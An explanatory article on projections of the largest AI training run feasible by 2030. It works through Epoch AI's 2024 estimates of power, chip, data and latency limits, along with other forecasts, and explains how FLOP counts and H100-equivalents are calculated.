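# Projections of the largest AI training run feasible by 2030

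## What these projections measure

A training run is the computation that turns data into an AI model. Thousands of specialized chips, and lately hundreds of thousands, adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, over weeks or months until its outputs are good enough. Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Because the totals are so large, people write them in powers of ten, so 2e29 FLOP means 2 x 10^29 operations.

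OpenAI's GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text in 2019, took about 2e21 FLOP to train. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2e25, or 10,000 times as much. The compute used in the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated to have used more than 1e26 FLOP. Projections for 2030 concern how long the growth in training compute can last.

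Epoch AI projects that if growth stays on trend, the largest training run of 2030 will use between 1e29 and 2e29 FLOP, exceeding GPT-4 by roughly as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The higher figure comes from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), and the lower one from *AI in 2030*, a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned. Others expect faster growth. *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, projects that a run of 2e28 FLOP will finish in March 2027, about two years before the trend would reach that size. Some analysts expect a slowdown, which would leave the largest run of 2030 well short of 1e29 FLOP.

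### Chips, speed and time

All of these figures come out of one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips x FLOP/s per chip x utilization x seconds of training

FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip can perform each second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 1e15 when it stores each number in 16 bits, and about 2e15 when it uses 8 bits, which is less precise. Utilization is the share of that peak speed that training achieves. It is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and analysts often assume 40%. Since developers own many kinds of chip, analysts convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed.

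In Epoch's example, 16 million H100-equivalents at 2e15 FLOP/s each have a combined peak of 3.2e22 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization they deliver about 1.3e22 FLOP/s, which over six months (about 1.6e7 seconds) comes to 2e29 FLOP. A developer could reach the same total in three months with about 30 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, the whole world had a little over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

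Public details of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B training run allow a check of the formula. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, the formula gives 4e25 FLOP, compared with Epoch's figure of 3.8e25.

Most leading models have no such disclosure, so the estimates are rougher. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, explained the method to Daniel Filan in *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. For Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch guessed the number of chips and the length of training from what it knew of Google's resources, then made a second estimate from the model's benchmark scores. The two roughly agreed, at about 5e25 FLOP, though Sevilla said the figure could be off by a factor of five. He added that models in internal testing may be two to four times larger than anything released. Every trend line to 2030 starts from estimates of this quality, but with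 growth of fourfold a year, an error of a factor of five moves the projected date by only a little over a year.

FLOP counts are easy to misread because they depend on numerical precision. Epoch's example uses the H100's 8-bit speed, while Dean counts 16-bit operations, so his 2e28 run would be a 4e28 run in Epoch's terms. Some of the historical growth in FLOP also came from developers moving to lower precision, which raises the count without adding chips. H100-equivalents depend on precision too. Epoch's 2024 report compared chips at 16 bits, but its data on AI chip ownership now uses each chip's maximum 8-bit speed. Epoch describes these conversions as approximate, because chips also differ in memory and software, and as most accurate for training.

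The remaining factor is the length of the run, which is partly a matter of choice. Epoch assumes that a run lasts between two and nine months. A developer could in principle train for years and reach almost any total amount of compute, but Sevilla told Filan that a ten-year run would be outperformed by one that started in the final year with better chips and methods.

### From power to FLOP

Much of the argument about 2030 concerns electricity, so the chip count has to be converted to power. An H100 draws up to 700 W by itself. The processors and networking around it roughly double that (a factor of 1.96 in Epoch's calculation), and cooling and power distribution add another 20%, for a total of about 1,700 W per chip. Meta's 16,000 H100s therefore needed about 27 MW.

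Epoch found that machine learning chips also do about 28% more work per watt each year. If that trend continued to 2030, they would be about four times as efficient as the H100, and an H100-equivalent would need about 425 W. A 5 GW site could then power about 12 million of them, which at 8-bit speed and 40% utilization would complete roughly 2e29 FLOP in 300 days. If the run lasts only 100 days, as GPT-4's is thought to have, Epoch gets about 7e28 (the rounded inputs here give 8e28). The 2e29 figure assumes a run of about ten months, longer than the nine-month maximum in Epoch's range.

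The power needed per chip is also open to dispute. Dean puts it at 1,000 W per H100-equivalent in 2024, falling to 550 W in 2027, so a gigawatt powers more chips in his forecast than in Epoch's. Later evidence doesn't fully settle the question. Epoch AI has converted the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed into chips, and the results imply about 1,900 W per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1,100 W two years later. That pace of improvement is close to what Epoch assumed in 2024, but the conversions are Epoch's own, so they aren't an independent check. The world total that The Decoder reported, over 10 GW for over 15 million H100-equivalents, implies closer to 700 W. If that figure includes all the overhead, Epoch's 2024 conversion was somewhat cautious.

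### What counts as one run

Until about 2024, the size of a training run was fairly well defined, because nearly all the compute went into pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of data, mostly text. This takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, such as code that must pass a test. The training procedure scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning is the main part of what developers call post-training, and it produced the "reasoning" models that have appeared since late 2024.

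Inference is running a trained model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. Training is an upfront cost, whereas the cost of inference rises with use. Inference also depends more on memory and on the links between chips, so FLOP/s measures its performance less well. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and chip links. By that measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

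Reinforcement learning makes the size of a training run harder to define because it involves a lot of inference, which may or may not be counted. The model has to generate attempts before they can be scored, a second model may judge them, and the simulated environment also needs compute. By one estimate, the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 started with tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and generated trillions of tokens. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, simulating games took roughly 100 times more compute than training the network, so the run is about 100 times larger if the simulation is counted.

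Dean counts training runs separately from the generation of synthetic data (training data that models write). In his breakdown of OpenAI's computing in 2024, training runs take 40% and synthetic data generation takes another 20%, so counting both as training would raise the total by half. He also expects pretraining to fall from 60% of the compute in training runs in 2024 to 5% by late 2027. By then, his imagined leading company has no large pretraining run under way. It keeps training a model from 2026, adding about 1e28 FLOP at a time, which could be counted as one very large run or several smaller ones.

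Epoch's two reports also differ in how they assume compute will be used. The 2024 limits from data and latency assume something like classic pretraining, with model size and dataset growing together. *AI in 2030* projects total training compute and allows that much of it may move to post-training and synthetic data. A 1e29 FLOP run in 2030 might therefore be very different from GPT-4's, and comparing their total compute is less informative about the models than comparing GPT-2's and GPT-4's was.

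### Four kinds of projection

Even with the units settled, people quote figures for 2030 side by side that answer different questions.

One kind of projection estimates the feasible ceiling, the largest run that physical supply would allow whether or not anyone pays for it. Epoch's 2024 report estimates this ceiling and leaves aside whether companies will spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch used forecasts of power supply growth from utilities and independent analysts, and assumed that a single company could get 10% to 40% of the supply for training. A developer willing to pay for new power stations and plan three to five years ahead could exceed this ceiling.

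A trend projection extends past growth and doesn't by itself account for supply. The 2024 report includes one, which multiplies Llama 3.1's 3.8e25 FLOP by 4.1 for each of six years to get about 2e29. This has caused a good deal of confusion because the report's estimate of the supply ceiling is the same number. Epoch found that the trend fits under the ceiling, but readers who see only "2e29 by 2030" can't tell whether it refers to the trend or the ceiling.

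Some trend projections measure power instead of FLOP. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, projects that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Epoch AI notes in its summary of the paper that the forecast does not model supply limits in detail and that the upper end may not be achievable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects 9 GW for the leading AI supercomputer of 2030. That figure is for a machine, which might host several runs at once or only part of one.

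A forecast of the run that someone will actually make is a stronger claim than a projection of what is feasible, since it has to cover money and intentions as well as supply. *AI in 2030* makes this kind of forecast. Its 1e29 is an extrapolation, but Epoch also calls the continuation of present trends the most likely outcome, with investment as the largest uncertainty. Dean's dated runs are also forecasts, though more conditional ones. He considers his estimates of chip production and of who will hold the chips fairly independent of the *AI 2027* story. To get from chips to runs, he also needs to estimate how a company splits its computing among different uses, and he labels that estimate "a best guess not an informed forecast".

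A developer's compute stock, meaning all the computing power it has available, is the figure most often mistaken for the size of a training run. Dean projects that each of the two or three largest developers will have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, about the number in Epoch's example of a 2e29 run. But he forecasts that the leading company will use only a fifth of its compute for training runs in the last quarter of 2027, and the rest for experiments, synthetic data, customers and other work. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI reports, is also a figure for the whole company. Compared with the 5 GW in the power calculation above, it could be mistaken for evidence that a 2e29 run is due in 2027.

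Chip stocks are hard to define because the chips a developer uses can differ from the chips that it or its parent company owns. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies, so a count of the chips they own would miss nearly all of it. Google owns far more chips than Google DeepMind can use, because it rents out a large part of them and needs more for its other products.

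## Epoch AI's 2024 estimate: the limits from power and chips

Epoch AI looked at four things that might stop training runs from growing about fourfold a year until 2030: electricity, chips, data, and the delays that build up when chips wait for one another. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. For each, Epoch projected the total supply in 2030 and estimated how much of it one developer could put into one run. Its ranges are 80% intervals, meaning Epoch thinks the true value has an 80% chance of falling inside them.

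### The power a run on trend would need

The estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on a cluster that needed 27 MW, about the average power use of 23,000 US households. If the trend in training compute continued, the largest run in 2030 would take 2e29 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama. A cluster 5,000 times the size of Llama's would need about 135 GW, more than a quarter of the 477 GW that the US generated on average in 2023.

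Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power needed. By 2030 chips would do about four times as much work per watt. Developers were moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the number of operations a chip completes for the same power. Runs were also getting longer, by about 20% a year since 2010, or threefold over six years. A longer run lets a smaller cluster do the same work, though it doesn't save energy. Together the three changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 leaves about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, which Epoch rounds to 6 GW.

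This figure depends heavily on the length of the run. Llama trained for 72 days, so a run three times as long would last about seven months. If the 2030 run also lasted 72 days, it would need about 17 GW. Part of the saving comes from counting 8-bit operations, which are less precise than the 16-bit ones Meta used.

Six gigawatts is a small share of total US generating capacity, which is about 1,200 GW. The difficulty was getting several gigawatts to one site, or to a few sites that a developer could link together. The largest industrial sites, such as aluminum smelters, draw about 1 GW, and all US data centers together used only about 20 GW on average in 2024.

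### Power for a single campus

A developer can power a campus from a plant next door or from the local grid. On-site supply is more reliable and saves on grid connection costs, and companies were already pursuing it in 2024. The largest example Epoch AI cited was an Amazon campus in Pennsylvania, with a contract for up to 960 MW from the 2.5 GW nuclear plant beside it. That maximum is 35 times what Llama's cluster needed. But two utilities were challenging the deal, arguing that it let Amazon avoid shared grid costs, and wanted to limit the company to the 300 MW it was already buying.

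Epoch doubted that on-site supply could get much larger by 2030. The US had at least 27 power plants larger than 2.5 GW, but long-term contracts probably covered much of their output. Epoch found only two US plants over 3 GW built since 2000, and one took about five years from construction permit to completion.

Larger campuses would therefore have to draw on the grid, and Epoch used Northern Virginia as a guide. It is the largest data center hub in the US, with nearly 300 data centers and about 5 GW of peak capacity. Dominion, the main electricity provider there, expected its data center load to quadruple in fifteen years, or about 10% growth a year. At that rate the region would have close to 10 GW by 2030.

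Industry statements and press reports suggested a similar scale. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that sites for 1 GW data centers exist but a 5 GW site would be hard to find. The press had also reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were tentatively planning a campus called Stargate, which would open in 2028 and might need up to 5 GW by 2030.

Epoch concluded that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for a run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The power conversion in the previous section gives roughly the same range. At 425 W per H100-equivalent, 1 GW is enough for about 1e28 FLOP in two months, and 5 GW is enough for a little over 2e29 in nine months. Reaching 3e29 would require somewhat better chips or higher utilization.

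The evidence for the upper end was thin. The 5 GW plan came from a press report about tentative discussions, and the Virginia figures cover a whole region. Dominion had connected more than 4 GW of data centers since 2019, so a utility can deliver that much power to one area in about five years. But that power was spread across many customers and sites, and nobody had yet delivered as much to a single site.

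The run length is also a weak point, because a 5 GW campus reaches 2e29 FLOP only if the run lasts about 300 days. Sevilla told Filan that runs typically lasted about 100 days, and that he expected them to become up to twice, and perhaps three times, as long.

Epoch AI later examined 38 leading language models released after 2020 and found that training time had grown about 40% a year, faster than the 20% a year in its 2024 calculation. However, it also estimated that a developer planning a run longer than 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months) would do better to start later, because algorithms were improving about threefold a year and chips were giving 35% more computing per dollar each year.

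That limit comes from a model of what a cost-minimizing developer would do. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a forum post, argued that two of the model's assumptions are false. It found that past run lengths were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper bounds, but that the data didn't support the behavior the model attributes to researchers. This dispute matters little for the 5 GW campus, because cutting the run from 300 days to 8.6 months lowers the total only from 2e29 to about 1.8e29 FLOP. Staying at 100 days would cut it by about two-thirds.

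### Power across all US data centers

A developer that can't get enough power at one campus could train across several, which Epoch AI judged technically feasible. The developer is then limited by its share of the power available to all AI data centers in the country.

Epoch first estimated the existing power capacity of US data centers. They were drawing a little over 20 GW on average, and data centers typically draw 40% to 60% of their rated power. That implies a capacity of 33 to 50 GW, and Epoch took 40 GW as its central figure. Using data from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, and adding an allowance for cooling and other overhead, Epoch also calculated a capacity of 36 GW for the end of 2023 and 48 GW for the end of 2024.

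It then assumed that capacity would grow 15% a year, reaching about 90 GW by 2030. AI data centers had about 3 GW at the end of 2023, or 8% of the total. If the other 37 GW, used for services such as web hosting and cloud storage, grew 8% a year, it would reach about 60 GW by 2030, leaving 30 GW for AI. That is a tenfold increase, or 47% a year. One developer might control 33% of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for training, so 26% of the 30 GW, or about 8 GW, could go into one run. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch gave an interval of 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

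The interval is wide largely because the AI figure is what remains after subtracting other uses from the total, so small differences in the total's growth rate have large effects on it. The table varies the growth rate across the 10% to 30% that Epoch considered achievable, and holds Epoch's 60 GW for other uses and its 26% share fixed.

| Growth in total capacity per year | Total in 2030 | Left for AI | Available to one run |
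|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 11 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% | 93 GW | 33 GW | 9 GW |
| 20% | 119 GW | 59 GW | 15 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 133 GW | 35 GW |

The 15% row differs slightly from Epoch's 8 GW because Epoch rounded intermediate figures. The power available to the run also depends on how fast other uses grow. Epoch assumed 8% a year, the low end of forecasts that ranged up to 11%. At 11%, other uses would take about 69 GW, leaving about 6 GW for the run.

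So the 8 GW estimate rests mainly on the 15% annual growth rate, which came from forecasts of what utilities would build. Dominion was planning for 10% to 15% a year, and NOVEC, another Virginia utility, for 17%. Goldman Sachs projected 15%, and EPRI used the same rate for a scenario in which AI expands rapidly. All of these rates were below recent growth. US data center capacity had grown about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, and Dominion's data center load had grown 24% a year from 2017 to 2023. The projects planned for 2024 and 2025 would raise growth to 32% a year if they finished on time.

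Epoch called its figure "arguably conservative" because it estimated what could be built from forecasts of what would be built. Utilities revise their plans when large customers appear. In 2022 Georgia Power said it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier, because of new data centers and factories. This suggests that utility plans are a poor guide to the maximum possible power supply, since they reflect expected demand.

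Money would not have been the main obstacle to faster growth. A gas power plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or about $2,500 with carbon capture, while the H100s that a kilowatt can run cost about $17,000. Epoch calculated that paying for its own gas plants with carbon capture, and for the electricity, would add about 20% to a developer's chip costs. That figure would rise to about 40% by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are becoming more efficient, so each dollar of chips draws more power. The US had also built gas plants quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of capacity between 2000 and 2010.

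The grid was harder to expand. New transmission lines take about ten years, new power plants were waiting about five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive. Epoch couldn't tell how far developers would get around these delays, so it cautiously used the forecasts as a ceiling. AI companies have since grown faster than 47% a year. OpenAI's data center power tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI, though one company can outgrow the industry for a while.

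To turn these inputs into intervals, Epoch AI gave each one a probability distribution and simulated many combinations. It also assumed that some inputs move together. For example, heavy investment in chips probably goes along with heavy investment in power, so Epoch AI gave their growth rates a correlation of 0.5.

Epoch's correlation between run length and power growth seems to have the wrong sign. Epoch lists it as positive 0.5, but its stated reason for the link is that developers will train for longer if power is scarce, which implies a negative correlation. If the model used the positive value, it combined fast power growth with long runs too often, which would make the intervals too wide.

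### The share of supply that one run can use

The 26% share affects the chip estimate as much as the power estimate. Epoch AI calculated the share from chip ownership because there was more data on chips than on power. It estimated how many chips each of the largest companies held at the start of 2024, in H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision.

Meta and Microsoft had each bought about 150,000 H100s by the end of 2023, according to the analyst firm Omdia. Epoch estimated that each had 150,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents, allowing for other chips and later purchases. Google's total was harder to estimate because the company designs its own chips, called TPUs, and publishes little about how many it has. Epoch started from an outside estimate of TPU shipments, guessed the mix of models, and arrived at 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Amazon probably had fewer than Google. Epoch put the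 world total at 1.5 million to 3.5 million, so Google, the largest holder, had about 33% (range 20% to 50%). Multiplying by the 80% that goes to training gave 26% (range 16% to 40%).

These ownership shares were reasonable for the time, though possibly slightly high. The midpoints for Google, Microsoft and Meta add up to about two-thirds of the world midpoint, while later Epoch AI data put those three plus Amazon and Oracle at 63% of the world total in early 2024. Google's share has since fallen to roughly 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

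Google DeepMind can use only some of Google's chips, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google DeepMind probably used less than half of what Google owned. The best-supplied developer therefore had well under 20%, the low end of the 2024 range, though Epoch expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares to grow. On the other hand, Epoch applied a share of the world's chips to the power of US data centers, and that share would be too low for a developer that keeps most of its chips in the US.

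The 80% for training has weaker support because it comes from a theoretical argument rather than data. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil argued that a developer should use about as much compute for training as for inference. A developer can often reach the same quality by training a model more or by using more compute each time it runs, and within limits, a tenfold increase in one allows about a tenfold cut in the other. For example, a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could switch to 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. The total is lowest when the two are about equal. Erdil noted that the argument fails if developers have already used up the ways of saving on inference.

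Equal spending would give training 50%, and Epoch reached 80% by assuming growth. If training and inference use equal compute in 2029, and training compute quadruples in 2030 while the developer is still serving its 2029 models, training uses four times as much compute as inference. (Epoch first describes this split as three-quarters and one-quarter, then settles on 80% and 20%, but using 75% would only lower the run share to 25%.) The 80% depends on training compute continuing to quadruple each year. If it doubled each year, training would get two-thirds, and with no growth it would get half. The estimate is slightly circular, because more compute is available for training if the trend Epoch was testing holds.

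Sevilla told Filan that he wanted more evidence before relying on the argument, and that Meta was using only a small fraction of its H100s for training. The argument also leaves out experiments, which use chips that could otherwise go to the main run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and all of its research and training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at about 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending at three companies.

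These figures are averages over a year or so, while Epoch's 80% describes the moment a large run starts. A developer could put most of its chips into one run for a few months, then move them to inference, and still have a low average. But a longer run raises the average. Keeping 80% of a fixed stock of chips on one run for 300 days would use about two-thirds of that year's compute. Epoch's most favorable assumptions about run length and run share are therefore hard to combine.

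### Chips

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents for about six months. Epoch AI reasoned that if one developer could get at most a fifth of global output, the world would have to produce about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. In 2024, Nvidia expected to ship up to 2 million H100s, and a developer with a quarter of those could complete a run of about 6e27 FLOP in six months. Chips were getting about 40% faster each year, which would make them about eight times faster by 2030, so manufacturers would still have to make about six times as many chips as in 2024.

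The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips on silicon discs called wafers. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside the processor and joined to it in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, packaging and memory were limiting output. TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 35,000 at the end of 2024, and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026, and much of their growth came from converting factories that had made ordinary memory, which can't continue indefinitely. SK Hynix, the largest supplier, expected demand for high-bandwidth memory to grow 60% a year, while one analyst firm expected production to grow 45%.

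Epoch also looked at chip companies' forecasts. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year, which Epoch took to mean about 35% more chips a year, since part of the growth would come from higher prices. AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, expected 70% growth, which Epoch converted to about 60%. Epoch settled on a range of 30% to 100% annual growth in the number of chips, with each year's new chips 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these imply that the total computing power of the chips sold grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. It has actually grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

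From these inputs, Epoch AI estimated that one developer could have about 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, enough for a 9e29 FLOP run. The interval was 20 million to 400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. Because the median estimate gives 100 million to a single run, the world would need almost 400 million in total, compared with the 100 million it would have to produce to support a 2e29 FLOP run.

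A simplified version of the calculation gives similar results. Suppose 2 million H100s were made in 2024, and each year after that chip production grows 60% and new chips are 44% faster than the previous year's. The world would then have about 230 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029 and 530 million at the end of 2030. A 26% share would be 60 million or 140 million, so the answer more than doubles during 2030. Sevilla gave a rougher, lower estimate when Filan asked him about 2030. He thought a single run using all of the world's chips might reach up to 1e30 FLOP. A 26% share of that would be about 3e29, or about 5e29 if he had counted 8-bit operations as Epoch did.

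The chip estimate has more room for error than the power estimate. If a developer could use only 6% of the world's chips, roughly OpenAI's share in 2025 after setting aside half for inference, the median would fall from 9e29 to about 2e29 FLOP, which would still be on trend. The same 6% of the 30 GW of AI power would be about 2 GW, the bottom of Epoch's interval and far short of the 6 GW that a run on trend needs.

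Wafer supply was a less immediate limit. At 28 chips per wafer, 2 million H100s would use about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of the annual capacity of the TSMC process that makes them. Epoch expected TSMC's output of advanced wafers to grow 5% to 20% a year and assumed that about 20% of them would go to AI chips. As an upper bound, it calculated that one developer could complete a training run of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP if TSMC devoted all of its most advanced capacity (5-nanometer and newer) to AI chips until 2030, with no shortage of packaging or memory.

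Nobody expected this to happen, though Apple did take about 90% of the output from TSMC's newest process, 3-nanometer, in 2023. Sevilla told Filan that TSMC might hold back because charging more to favor AI would drive away other customers, and TSMC didn't know whether AI demand would last. In the longer run, he thought, wafer output might depend on how many lithography machines ASML could build, because only that Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

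Epoch's median chip estimate, 100 million H100-equivalents, would require more than 40 GW at 425 W each. That is close to the top of the power interval and about five times the 8 GW that Epoch thought one developer could get.

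## Epoch AI's 2024 estimate: data, latency and the combined figure

A developer with 100 million H100-equivalents and enough power to run them would still need enough data to train on. The run would also have to finish while it was still useful, and adding chips can't speed up some steps in training. Epoch AI treated data and latency as limits alongside chips and power, then combined all four.

### From tokens to FLOP

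In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that training a language model is most efficient with about 20 tokens of data for each parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained. Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the rule converts a quantity of data directly into a quantity of compute. A dataset of D tokens calls for a model with D/20 parameters, and

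training compute = 6 x D x (D / 20) = 0.3 x D²

Twice as much data supports a run four times as large, because the model grows along with the dataset. The largest known training datasets as of 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7e25 FLOP for that amount, close to the largest runs of the time.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates. That is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, using about 8e28 FLOP. Epoch expected the stock of public text to grow 7% a year, reaching 750 trillion tokens by 2030 and raising the limit to 1.7e29 FLOP. On these figures, text alone would nearly support the 2e29 FLOP run that the trend implies, which would need about 820 trillion tokens.

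Epoch's estimate of the data stock is uncertain. Counting only compiled collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, Epoch got as little as 100 trillion tokens. Adding private text raised the total to as much as 3,000 trillion. Because compute scales with the square of the data, this thirtyfold range becomes a 900-fold range in compute, from about 3e27 to 3e30 FLOP.

The 500 trillion token figure also assumes that repeated training on the same text is useful. Epoch AI cut the stock to a fifth because much web text is too poor to be worth training on. It then assumed that a developer would train on the remaining text five times and counted each pass as new text, which cancels the cut. If repeated passes taught the model nothing, the usable stock would be 100 trillion tokens and the limit would fall 25-fold, to 3e27 FLOP.

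Copyright could shrink the stock too. Epoch thought the effect on quantity would be small, because individual authors can rarely prove that a developer used their work, and large publishers can sell licenses, as The Atlantic and Vox Media had done with OpenAI. It expected a larger effect on quality, since the owners of books and newspapers are the most able to object.

The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They do less arithmetic per token, so training on all the available text takes less total compute. Epoch AI estimated that the difference is typically tenfold or more but did not account for it, because researchers understood the scaling of these models poorly. Even a tenfold reduction would lower the limit set by today's web text to 8e27 FLOP, which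 the trend would pass in about 2028. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post partly about these models, predicts that natural text will run out around 2029.

A developer that runs out of data can still use more compute by training a larger model on the same tokens, though the gain would be smaller than under the Chinchilla rule. Epoch calculated that a developer might depart from the rule by a factor of up to 3,000 before further compute became ten times less effective. The data limit therefore marks where scaling starts to get less efficient, whereas a power limit restricts what a developer can physically run.

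### Images and video

Epoch AI also included images and video in the stock of training data. It estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion seconds of video, mostly from YouTube, which has some 14 billion videos averaging just over ten minutes. It also estimated that there are about 10 trillion images, since people take roughly a trillion a year.

It is hard to say how much text an image is worth, because the number of tokens used to represent one varies widely. One model used 1,024 tokens per image, OpenAI charged its customers for 255, and an experimental method used 32 tokens from a small vocabulary, which carry about as much information as 22 text tokens. Epoch took 22 as its central guess for an image or a second of video, within a range of 2 to 290. The 20 trillion images and seconds of video would then add about 440 trillion tokens.

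Epoch AI concluded that images and video might each contribute as much data as text, tripling the total and allowing training runs ten times larger. Its central estimates imply a smaller increase. Images and video together add slightly less than the 500 trillion tokens of text, so the total does not quite double and compute rises about 3.5-fold, to between 2e29 and 3e29 FLOP. Tripling the data would take about 50 tokens per item.

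The conversion rate from images and video to tokens accounts for much of the uncertainty. At 2 tokens per item, images and video add almost nothing and the limit stays near 9e28 FLOP. At 290 tokens, they amount to more than ten times all the text on the web, and the limit is about 1e31 FLOP. Audio adds much less, at 50 to 100 trillion tokens, and Epoch left it out of the model.

Epoch AI's final range for 2030 was 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, allowing runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. It illustrated the top end with a set of generous assumptions:

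- 2 quadrillion tokens of text on the web, plus 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for 6 quadrillion in total
- a doubling of that stock by 2030, to 12 quadrillion
- filtering that removes 80%, leaving 2.4 quadrillion
- ten passes through what remains, for about 24 quadrillion

Epoch found little research on whether a token of video teaches a model as much as a token of text. Some experiments had shown that training on speech and text together improves performance. Epoch also acknowledged that pictures and video might do little for a model's reasoning, the ability developers most want from larger runs.

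### Synthetic data

Epoch AI expected synthetic data to help, but left it out of all of these figures because the research was young and the evidence mixed. Synthetic data could help because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, test each one, and train on those that pass. Essays and research ideas are much harder to check automatically, and a model trained mostly on other models' writing may get worse, a problem called model collapse. In 2024 nobody had shown the method working at scale for pretraining a leading model.

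Epoch estimated the compute needed to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer has a model with N parameters and wants to train a new one with ten times the compute. Training compute grows with the square of model size, so the new model has about 3.2N parameters, and training it on one token takes 6 x 3.2N, or about 19N FLOP. The old model has to write that token well enough for the new one to learn from it. It can do this by reasoning step by step with ten times the usual compute, according to the tradeoff between training and inference that Erdil's argument relied on. Running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so writing the token takes 10 x 2N, or 20N FLOP.

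Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total. If compute grows fourfold a year, this causes a delay of only six months. But the result depends on how much extra reasoning is needed to reach a given quality. If it took 100 times the usual compute to reach the same standard, generation would take ten times as much compute as training. Epoch AI noted that the benefit of extra reasoning usually levels off after a 10- to 100-fold increase, so the tenfold increase it assumed is near the lower end of that range.

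The reasoning models released since then learn from their own checked attempts. This is close to what Epoch AI described, but it happens in post-training and mainly where answers are easy to verify. Epoch AI gives synthetic data a larger role in its 2025 projection.

### The latency limit

Chips work in parallel, but training also has steps that must happen in order. The chips process one batch of tokens, work out how the weights should change, and update the weights. The next batch starts from the updated weights, so it has to wait. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it. Once the batch has gone through every layer, the corrections travel back through all of them in reverse. However many chips a developer adds, a run can't be shorter than

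number of batches x number of layers x minimum delay per layer

Epoch AI estimated the delay per layer from hardware measurements. A layer does four matrix multiplications in a row, and in a very large run several chips share each one and must exchange results before the next can start. Launching a multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the H100's predecessor, and exchanging results among chips in the same eight-chip server takes another 9.2. The total is 13.7 microseconds per multiplication. With four multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, the minimum is about 110 microseconds per layer per batch.

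Epoch used a batch size of 60 million tokens, the rumored maximum for GPT-4, and rounded the delay up to 120 microseconds. It found that the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters. Epoch's formula for model depth gives such a model about 900 layers, so each batch would take at least a tenth of a second. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches, which would take the full nine months. The run would use 6e31 FLOP.

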